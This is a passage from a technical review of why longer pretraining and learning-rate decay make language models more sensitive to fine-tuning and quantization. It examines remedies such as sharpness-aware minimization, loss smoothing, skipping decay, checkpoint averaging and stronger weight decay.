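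The researchers plotted only learning rates that kept C4 perplexity below 6. A model this small can't plausibly reach a perplexity of 6 on web text, so the plotted values are probably log perplexity, which is the loss. If the noise results use the same scale, they show that sensitivity grew when measured by loss, but not necessarily when measured in perplexity points, which is a stricter test.

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each model. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best result on each fine-tuning task, some of the harm disappeared. The results for six datasets were:

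| Fine-tuning dataset | C4 worsens at large token budgets | Fine-tuning task worsens at large token budgets |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Yes | No |
| Python code | Yes | No |
| MR (film reviews) | Yes | No |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | Yes | Yes |
| TREC (types of question) | No | Yes |
| SIQA (social situations) | No | No |

### How the best learning rate changes with the token budget

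Springer and colleagues explain the different outcomes by how the best fine-tuning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. A lower rate moves the weights a shorter distance, which can offset the higher sensitivity. They describe three cases:

- If the best rate stays constant, both the pretraining loss and the fine-tuning loss eventually get worse.
- If it falls slowly, the fine-tuning loss can keep improving while the pretraining loss gets worse.
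- If it falls quickly, both keep improving.

The distance the weights move during fine-tuning is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so by the quadratic formula, the rise in pretraining loss is roughly proportional to the curvature times the square of the learning rate. If the curvature grows tenfold, the learning rate must fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to keep that rise constant. The table below applies this to the invented figures from the first section, in which the rise after a fixed perturbation grows tenfold.

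| Token budget | Total loss, constant rate | Total loss, rate falls 10% per doubling | Total loss, rate falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 2× | 3.50 | 3.48 | 3.45 |
| 4× | 3.55 | 3.46 | 3.36 |
| 8× | 3.75 | 3.52 | 3.31 |

Lowering the learning rate slowly moves the best budget from 2× to 4×, and lowering it quickly leaves no turning point in this range. A developer could also protect pretrained ability by choosing a rate below the best one, but the model would learn the new task less well.

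The three cases describe most of the small-model results. RTE matches the case where the best rate stays constant, SIQA the case where it falls quickly, and mathematics, code and film reviews the case where it falls slowly. TREC fits none of them, because only the fine-tuning task got worse. The account also gives no way to predict how the best rate will change for a new dataset.

### Forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss

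A high learning rate in fine-tuning might cause more forgetting only because the model learns more of the new task. Rofin and colleagues tested this by comparing models at the same fine-tuning loss. They fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates. They measured general ability by average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

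Among models with the same training loss on Anthropic-HH, those trained at higher learning rates had lower general accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that models forget only because their capacity is limited and new knowledge displaces old. If that were the whole explanation, models that fit the new data equally well should have forgotten about the same amount.

The high-rate models may have forgotten more because their weights moved farther. Rofin and colleagues also argue that this cannot easily explain the gap, because all the models reached the same loss. But models can reach the same loss after moving very different distances, and in the experiments of Springer and colleagues, the distance grew with the learning rate.

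To see how fine-tuning changed the models internally, Rofin and colleagues compared their activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, on the same text before and after fine-tuning. At a given layer, they found the k directions along which the activations varied most in each model. Each set of directions spans a subspace, and the principal angles measure how far one subspace is tilted from the other. If the rows of Q and Q′ are the two sets of directions, the mean principal angle is

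(1/k) · [arccos(s₁) + … + arccos(sₖ)],

where s₁, …, sₖ are the singular values of QQ′ᵀ. Two planes in three-dimensional space that share a line and meet at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so the mean is 30. Two identical models have a mean angle of zero.

At equal fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates led to larger angles. In Gemma 3, the angle closely tracked a second measure of change based on sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations down into many simpler features.

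### Why larger steps change more for the same progress

Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 fine-tuning steps of OLMo-1B, when most of the difference between learning rates arose. Along each step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance, while the loss fell more and more slowly. Larger steps therefore changed the activations more relative to how much they reduced the loss.

For a simple version of this argument, suppose a step of size α lowers the fine-tuning loss by α − ½cα², where c is the curvature of that loss along the step, and turns the activations by an angle proportional to α. The change in angle per unit of progress is then proportional to

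1/(1 − ½cα).

With c = 1, this is 1.11 for a step size of 0.2 and 1.67 for a step size of 0.8, so the larger steps turn the activations 50 per cent more to reach the same loss. Doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the step size. As cα approaches 2, the stability limit of gradient descent, the step still changes the activations but reduces the loss by less and less.

Higher curvature should make a fixed learning rate behave like a larger one. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints at the same learning rate, updates to the later checkpoints more often stepped past the point of lowest loss along the update direction, and the activations of those checkpoints changed direction faster. This explanation assumes that high curvature in the pretraining loss, where sharpness is measured during pretraining, carries over to the fine-tuning loss. That seems likely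 when both losses come from predicting text, but it may not hold for every dataset.

They reproduced the effect of the learning rate in a diagonal network, a model small enough to inspect weight by weight. It multiplies two lists of weights, u and v, entry by entry, and the 100 products wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ are the coefficients of a linear regression. Pretraining had made the coefficients at positions 23 to 66 nonzero, while the new task needed nonzero coefficients at positions 0 to 45. There were fewer training examples than coefficients, so many different settings of the weights fitted the new data perfectly.

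Both large and small steps brought the training loss close to zero. The new task did not need the network's coefficients in positions 46 to 66, and the network kept much of them with small steps but lost more with large steps. In other runs at a single learning rate, networks that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

A possible explanation is that every unneeded coefficient adds curvature, since the trace of the Hessian at zero loss is a weighted sum of all the uᵢ² + vᵢ². Large steps on random batches push the weights towards flatter solutions, and in this model, forgetting the unneeded coefficients is one way to reach them without raising the fine-tuning loss.

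### Forgetting when the pretraining rate falls

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of several language models for 500 steps and measured the drop in general accuracy. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, the drop grew suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. The angle between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed nearly the same for checkpoints from the long phase of constant learning rate, then rose sharply at the same point.

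The timing matches the rise in SmolLM3's sensitivity to noise and rounding, which suggests that learning-rate decay affects fine-tuning as well. But this evidence is also correlational, and the short decay that the same researchers ran themselves did not raise sensitivity.

As with loss, a larger drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean the fine-tuned model is worse, because the base model may have improved. The angle avoids this problem because it does not depend on the base model's accuracy.

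Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that does not reduce performance on the new task. But they compared models by training loss, so their main results cannot show how low the rate can go before answers to new instructions get worse.

### Other ways to fine-tune

The harm from long pretraining may also depend on how abruptly the training data changes. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment on Anthropic-HH and TULU with three methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning. Another, called replay, mixed a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The third, loss smoothing, minimized

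(1 − α) · pretraining loss + α · fine-tuning loss,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of training and staying at 1 afterwards.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results as the pretraining token budget grew. This supports the original finding, but the experiments used the same base model. Replay reduced the decline. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or improved, and the best single result on TULU came from the checkpoint with the longest pretraining.

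Loss smoothing does not change the checkpoint, so the checkpoint remains just as sensitive to a given weight change. The method probably works by changing the direction in which the weights move. While the objective includes the pretraining loss, it penalizes steps that sharply raise that loss, so the weights tend to move in flatter directions. OLMo-1B's pretraining therefore does not make catastrophic overtraining inevitable. But loss smoothing needs access to pretraining data and extra computation at the start of fine-tuning.

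These later experiments do not settle whether larger models reverse at larger budgets, because Patil and colleagues used a model with one billion weights, and Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of one to three billion.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers using a score as feedback, may cause less forgetting. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues found that it favours solutions whose predictions stay close to the base model's. If the weights also move less, high curvature should do less damage, but their work doesn't address how forgetting changes with pretraining length.

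*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a more direct comparison of reinforcement learning from checkpoints at 5,000 and 50,000 pretraining steps. The later checkpoint reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task and used shorter answers. With an added penalty on long answers, training succeeded only from the later checkpoint. Longer pretraining helped the model learn this task, but the comparison did not measure what the model forgot.

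Low-rank adapters, another common method, leave the original weights fixed and add to each chosen matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) studies this method. It limits the directions in which the network can change, but does not by itself keep the change small or away from directions in which the loss rises steeply. Testing for progressive sensitivity would require training the same adapter on early and late checkpoints and comparing forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

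### Loss barriers between fine-tuned copies

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, seem at first to contradict progressive sensitivity, because they found that networks usually become more stable as training goes on. Their test starts with two copies of a network. They change the weights of one copy slightly, then train both on the same data in the same order. Afterwards, they compute the training loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, θ and θ′. The loss barrier is the largest value of

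L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. If both copies finish with a loss of 0.15 and the loss halfway between them is 0.95, the barrier is at least 0.8. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies ended in the same valley of the loss.

A noise test measures how much a weight change immediately harms the network, while a barrier shows whether later training takes two copies of the network to different regions of the loss landscape. Another difference is that when the copies are fine-tuned models, the barrier is computed from the loss on the new task rather than the pretraining loss.

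Steepness alone cannot create a barrier. Along a straight line between two points in a bowl-shaped valley, the loss never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the ends, however steep the sides are. A checkpoint in a narrow valley can therefore be very sensitive to noise and still have a barrier of zero, because training brings both copies back to the bottom. If a checkpoint is on a flat ridge between two valleys, noise might raise the loss only slightly but still cause the copies to end up in different valleys, with a barrier between them.

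The difference is greatest at the start of training. An untrained network has learned nothing that noise could damage, yet Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start created a barrier in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The same change after only 0.5 per cent of training created a much smaller barrier. Halfway through training, only changes of about a tenth of the initial weight scale created one.

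Frankle and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar early transition. They trained copies of a network on differently ordered random batches and found that, after an initial period, the differences in order no longer led the copies to different valleys of the loss landscape. A network can become more stable in this sense while also becoming more sensitive to noise added to its weights.

Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other. Checkpoints from the end of pretraining gave smaller barriers than checkpoints from the first 0.24 per cent of pretraining. Networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has 10, were more stable than networks trained in the reverse order.

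Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a text-understanding model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that MultiBERT may have overfitted its pretraining data, which it processed about 100 times, and they connect this to catastrophic overtraining. As support, they note that the last checkpoint had the lowest accuracy on these two tasks before fine-tuning, at 44 and 47 per cent. This is weak evidence, because each task has only two possible answers and a model that had not yet learned either task would score about 50 per cent by guessing.

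After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy on all five tasks. On QNLI, accuracy rose from 84 to 89 to 91 per cent across the three checkpoints, even though the barriers were largest at the last one. Larger barriers therefore did not make the model worse at the new task. They can make it harder to merge two fine-tuned copies by averaging their weights, because the averaged model may have a higher loss than either copy.

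In the image classifiers, copies that ended farther apart had higher barriers, but in the fine-tuned language models, the distance between copies had little or no correlation with the barrier.

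## Training methods that lower sensitivity

Using a lower learning rate during fine-tuning or smoothing the loss reduces forgetting but does not change the pretrained checkpoint. Other methods change pretraining so that the checkpoint degrades less when it is later modified. For example, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights are slightly perturbed.

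### The SAM update

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2021. It looks for weights θ at which even the worst change of length up to ρ leaves the loss low, and it approximates that change with the gradient step described earlier. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ and move the weights uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute a second gradient at this new point.
3. Return to θ and update the weights with the second gradient.

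Two gradients per step roughly double the computation. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, the AdamW optimizer turned the second gradient into a weight update.

For small ρ, the second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖. The added term is ρ times the gradient of ‖g‖, so SAM approximately minimizes L + ρ‖g‖. In a valley with cross-section ½λx², ‖g‖ equals λ|x|. Minibatch noise keeps x away from zero, so moving along the valley to where the curvature λ is smaller can lower the penalty ρ‖g‖.

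The measure of curvature that SAM penalizes depends on the batch size. According to Wen, Ma and Li, as cited by Watts and colleagues, SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue when each batch contains the whole dataset, and the trace when each batch contains one example. A dataset of two examples shows why. Suppose the loss on the first curves only along weight x, with curvature 100, and the loss on the second curves only along weight y, with curvature 60. The average loss then has eigenvalues 50 and 30, and a trace of 80. With both examples in the batch, SAM penalizes the larger eigenvalue, 50. With one example per batch, it penalizes 100 on the first and 60 on the second, which average to 80, the trace.

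With both examples in the batch, the worst weight change lies along x and raises the loss by ½ρ² × 50. Lowering the curvature along y would not change this rise. With one example per batch, the rise is ½ρ² × 100 for the first example and ½ρ² × 60 for the second. The average is ½ρ² × 80, or ½ρ² times the trace, so it depends on both curvatures.

Watts and colleagues expected their batches to be small enough for SAM to reduce the trace. But each batch held 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262,000 predictions, so it is unclear how closely their training resembled the single-example case.

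Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the weights during training by a total distance ρ. With ρ set to 0.05 and 60 million weights, the typical change is about 0.0000065 per weight. Noise of 2.5 per cent on a weight of 0.02 would be nearly 80 times as large. SAM can therefore protect a network against realistic modifications only if it flattens the loss well beyond ρ.

### SAM in small models

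Watts and colleagues trained language models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. For each model and token budget, they ran both AdamW and SAM at the learning rate that gave AdamW the lowest pretraining loss, a choice that favours AdamW.

The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on computer code (StarCoder), mathematics (GSM8K and StackMathQA), instructions (Tülu-3) and texts about music (MusicPile), running many learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They then looked for each model's lowest pretraining loss at a given fine-tuning loss, so that a model could not look robust merely because it learned little of the new task.

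Fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss of the 60-million-weight model by 0.5 when it had been pretrained with AdamW, but by only 0.1 when it had been pretrained with SAM. Both versions were pretrained on 192 billion tokens and compared at equal fine-tuning loss. SAM's advantage was largest for StarCoder and MusicPile and smallest for Tülu-3, probably because Tülu-3 is more like the pretraining text. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models had a similar or slightly higher loss than the AdamW models, so a developer who compared only base models would have had no reason to choose SAM.

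SAM's advantage grew as the token budget rose from 12 to 192 billion. The AdamW models became more sensitive over this range, but their tuned peak learning rate also fell from 0.001 to 0.0003, so the lower rate, the extra tokens or both could have caused the increase. SAM used the same rates, so the change in learning rate does not affect the comparison between optimizers at a given budget. At 800 tokens per weight, SAM's advantage was also larger in the models with 60 and 150 million weights than in the smallest one.

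Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM helps only because it trains more slowly, in which case a SAM model would resemble an AdamW model that had stopped earlier, before it became fragile. They compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. For each dataset, they chose a fine-tuning loss that every checkpoint could reach and recorded the lowest pretraining loss among the runs that reached it.

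Starting from the same base loss, SAM models consistently forgot less than AdamW models. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the AdamW models became more fragile as their base loss approached about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving. Slower training alone does not explain this difference, because both sets of models would then follow the same curve.

SAM needs twice as much computation per step as AdamW, and the comparison does not correct for this. But training the AdamW models longer to match would probably not help on these three datasets, where longer training had made them worse after fine-tuning. The SAM models might also get worse if trained for longer than was tested.

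SAM also helped when fine-tuning already included protection against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation adds the penalty

λ · [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + … ],

which holds each weight θᵢ near its pretrained value θᵢ*, more tightly if its estimated importance Fᵢ is high. With this penalty, SAM models still offered a better balance between learning and forgetting than AdamW models on StarCoder and MusicPile.

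SAM also reduced the damage from weight changes that involve no training. In the 60-million-weight model trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. At the largest training budgets, the rise with SAM was between a third and a half of the rise with AdamW. Gaussian noise also did less damage to models trained with SAM, and the difference was again largest at the largest budget. Because this noise was weak, the rounding results are stronger evidence.

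### SAM at the end of pretraining

Curvature rises mainly while the learning rate falls, so SAM may be needed only then. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-weight model on 192 billion tokens, using AdamW for the first 90 per cent and SAM for the final 10 per cent, while the learning rate decayed. This reduced both forgetting on StarCoder and damage from 4-bit rounding, compared with using AdamW throughout. It kept much of the benefit of using SAM for the whole run but added only about 10 per cent to the computation.

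Watts and colleagues then tried the same method on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Its developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a stage on higher-quality text during which the learning rate falls linearly. Watts and colleagues ran this stage twice, once with AdamW and once with SAM, for 50 billion tokens each. SAM's second gradient added only about 1 per cent to the computation of pretraining and mid-training combined.

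Before fine-tuning, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 per cent on ten benchmarks and the SAM model averaged 42.9. The researchers fine-tuned both, chose runs with equal fine-tuning loss and measured how far each model's average fell below 43.2. This slightly favours AdamW, because the SAM model started 0.3 points below that baseline.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Fine-tuning tokens | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
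|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 80 million | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 50 million | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 50 million | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | 50 million | No figure given |

Watts and colleagues give conflicting accounts of MusicPile. They claim in their results that SAM improved robustness on all four datasets, but write in their conclusion that it did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The conclusion is probably more reliable, because they single out this dataset there as an open problem. In the small models, the gain on MusicPile was among the largest, so results from small models may not predict which datasets SAM will help with in larger ones.

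Rounding to 4 bits lowered the benchmark average to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. Measured from 43.2, the drop was 40 per cent smaller with SAM. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, on which the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 per cent and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop was 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM, only 17 per cent less. Rounding may have done so much more harm on GSM8K because a mathematics answer takes several steps, and one wrong step can spoil it.

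### How much curvature explains

Watts and colleagues tested whether lower curvature accounts for these gains by fine-tuning the 60-million-weight models on StarCoder and measuring κ, the curvature along the direction in which the weights moved. At a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0004, κ rose with the token budget under both optimizers, but it was lower under SAM at every budget and rose more slowly.

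Models with lower curvature forgot less, but curvature did not accurately predict how much they forgot. The quadratic formula usually overstated the damage in these models, and it was further off for AdamW than for SAM, so it exaggerated SAM's advantage. For example, if the formula predicted that loss would rise by 0.8 for an AdamW model and 0.2 for a SAM model, but the actual increases were 0.5 and 0.18, it would show a fourfold advantage for SAM when the actual advantage was less than threefold.

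When the gradient is small, an overestimate means that the loss has lower curvature farther along the path than at the checkpoint. Curvature at the checkpoint is then a reasonable way to compare two training methods, but only a rough guide to how much a perturbation will damage either model.

Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM works by flattening the loss along the fine-tuning direction, not by shortening the distance the weights move. The lower κ supports the claim about flattening, but κ does not measure how far the weights moved, so testing the claim about distance requires comparing the distances directly. The two models also move in different directions during fine-tuning, so κ depends on both the checkpoint and its fine-tuning run.

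### Methods that need little extra computation

Other methods change only the settings of ordinary training, or combine weights that training has already produced. Two studies tested such changes in larger models than Watts and colleagues used. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, left out learning-rate decay, and Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the penalty on large weights. Both measured how well the fine-tuned model did on its tasks, not how much pretrained ability it lost. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured damage from rounding. Across these four studies, the largest models in each kind of test were:

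| Method | Largest model fine-tuned | Largest model rounded | Extra training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM throughout | 150 million | 150 million | About 100% |
| SAM during decay only | 1 billion | 1 billion | About 100% of the decay phase |
| Higher peak learning rate | 60 million | 7 billion | None |
| Shorter decay | 60 million | 60 million | None |
| No decay | 8 billion | 8 billion | None |
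| Averaging checkpoints from one run | None | 1 billion | Almost none |
| Averaging separately trained models | None | 32 billion | One more decay run per added model |
| Stronger weight decay | 4 billion | 160 million | None |

### Higher learning rates and shorter decay

A higher peak learning rate lowers the limit on curvature during training. Watts and colleagues tried five peak rates between 0.0001 and 0.003 on a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens. The base model had its lowest loss at 0.0003, but the balance between learning and forgetting kept improving up to 0.003, and so did robustness to 4-bit rounding. The improvement in forgetting appeared with both cosine and WSD schedules.

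A learning rate of 0.003 raises the base model's loss, but the gain after StarCoder fine-tuning outweighed this increase. For a developer who plans only slight modifications, the gain might be too small to do so. Sometimes a higher rate barely raises the base loss, as in the 160-million-weight models of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues. Where several rates give nearly the same base loss, the highest seems the best choice.

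A shorter learning-rate decay gives the weights less time to settle into sharp regions of the loss. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the decay in a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, always lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak. A decay over the last 20 per cent of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay they tried, 5 per cent, gave the model that forgot least. A 10 per cent decay was better than a 20 per cent one for 4-bit rounding.

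These results also bear on the dispute over tokens and learning-rate decay. All the models trained on 192 billion tokens, but the decay covered 9.6 billion of them in the shortest case and 38.4 billion in the 20 per cent case. The longer decay produced the more sensitive model, so time at low learning rates can raise sensitivity even with the number of tokens fixed. Watts and colleagues ran this comparison at only one token count, so it does not establish whether tokens have a separate effect.

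### Pretraining without decay

Yano and colleagues pretrained models with one billion and eight billion weights. They compared holding the learning rate constant after warmup with cosine, linear and WSD schedules that lowered it to zero or to a tenth of its peak. In some runs they added a mid-training stage, again with and without decay. They then fine-tuned every model on Tülu-3 data at a range of learning rates and kept the rate that gave the best instruction following.

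The table compares the model without any decay with the best decayed model on each measure:

| Model and training | Increase in loss before fine-tuning | Change in average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.071 | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion weights, with mid-training | 0.062 | +0.8 points |
| 8 billion weights, with mid-training | 0.102 | +1.1 points |
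| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | +0.7 points |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 0.055 | +1.4 points |

The shorter runs of the smaller model used about 350 billion tokens. Yano and colleagues list 500 billion tokens for the larger model, but its 80,000 steps of 12.6 million tokens each come to about a trillion.

Leaving out decay improved the average score slightly but consistently. In the first two comparisons, the gains came from instruction following and a test of truthfulness. But not every ability improved. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the eight-billion-weight model without decay scored 42.7 per cent, while the best model with decay scored 43.7 per cent.

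Decay raised the Hessian trace of the smaller model to two or three times its value without decay. Across the seven schedules, a higher trace went with a lower score after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but seven models are too few to estimate the strength of the link well. Without decay, the smaller model did best at a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0003, while every decayed version did best at 0.0001. This agrees with the curvature measurements, since a flatter model should tolerate larger steps.

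Fine-tuning may also reduce the disadvantage of leaving out decay. Yano and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during fine-tuning, which would let the weights settle towards the bottom of the valley. People who use the base model without fine-tuning it don't get this benefit. Developers could serve both groups by releasing the constant-rate checkpoint and a copy with decay, which would require only one long pretraining run.

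### Averaging weights

Averaging can lower the loss without lowering the learning rate, because it cancels part of the weights' side-to-side swings across the valley. If five checkpoints lie at independent positions across a valley with cross-section ½λx², the excess loss at their mean is, on average, a fifth of that at a single checkpoint. In the valley described earlier, this would reduce the excess loss from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced it to 0.026. Unlike a long decay, averaging does not give the weights time to move into a narrower part of the valley.

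Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging on a 160-million-weight model trained at a constant learning rate on 100 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and averaged the latest five. Before rounding, the averaged model had a lower loss than the constant-rate model but a higher one than the copies trained with learning-rate decay. After its weights were rounded to 3 bits, it had a lower loss than any of those copies.

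Averaging consecutive public checkpoints of OLMo-1B gave a better model than the final checkpoint, both before and after rounding, even though the developers had saved the checkpoints at intervals chosen for other purposes.

Developers can also average models from separate runs, a method called model souping. For the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, the developers trained several copies of each through the final decay on high-quality data in different configurations, then averaged the results. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that 3-bit rounding did less damage to each average than to any of the models that went into it. The released version of SmolLM3, which averages a preference-trained model (weighted 0.9) and an earlier mid-training checkpoint (weighted 0.1), also lost less from rounding than either of them.

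Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that averaging the weights of several models produces a model in a flatter region of the loss. Averaging works only if no loss barrier separates the models. The researchers tested averaged models only by rounding their weights, so the effect of averaging on forgetting is unknown.

### Stronger weight decay

In AdamW, weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times a coefficient, usually 0.1, times the weight. The two-layer linear network gives a reason to expect stronger weight decay to help. The part of the damage from noise that grows with training is

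dγ²(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

so a penalty on the squared weights is also a penalty on sensitivity.

Normalization layers make the effect harder to predict. With them, smaller weights can make noise of a fixed size more harmful, but they also make each training step larger relative to the weights, which acts like a higher learning rate and could lead to a flatter region.

Among 160-million-weight models with similar loss, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding weights to 3 or 4 bits did somewhat less damage to those trained with stronger weight decay. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect.

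Han and colleagues pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks in reasoning, language understanding and safety. With 20 pretraining tokens per weight, a weight decay coefficient of 1.0 gave the best average on the reasoning tasks in all four groups of models. Loss before fine-tuning was lowest at coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0, so raising the coefficient somewhat above the usual 0.1 improved the models both before and after fine-tuning.

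With 140 tokens per weight, the lowest base loss and the best results after fine-tuning required different coefficients. A one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model had a base loss of 2.609 at the usual coefficient of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Both higher settings gave better results after fine-tuning than 0.1 did, and 0.3 gave the best, although its base loss was 0.012 higher than at 0.1.

Han and colleagues propose three explanations, none of which involves curvature. With stronger weight decay, a linear classifier predicted topic and sentiment more accurately from the model's activations. The rank of the product of the query and key matrices in attention also fell, by about half at a weight decay coefficient of 1.0. Finally, the model overfitted its training text less.

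Any of these could make a new task easier to learn without making the old abilities more robust, so the fine-tuning results are not direct evidence of lower sensitivity. The longest runs also stopped at 140 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B reached its best instruction-tuned performance at about 2,300. It is unknown whether stronger weight decay would prevent the decline OLMo-1B showed after that point.
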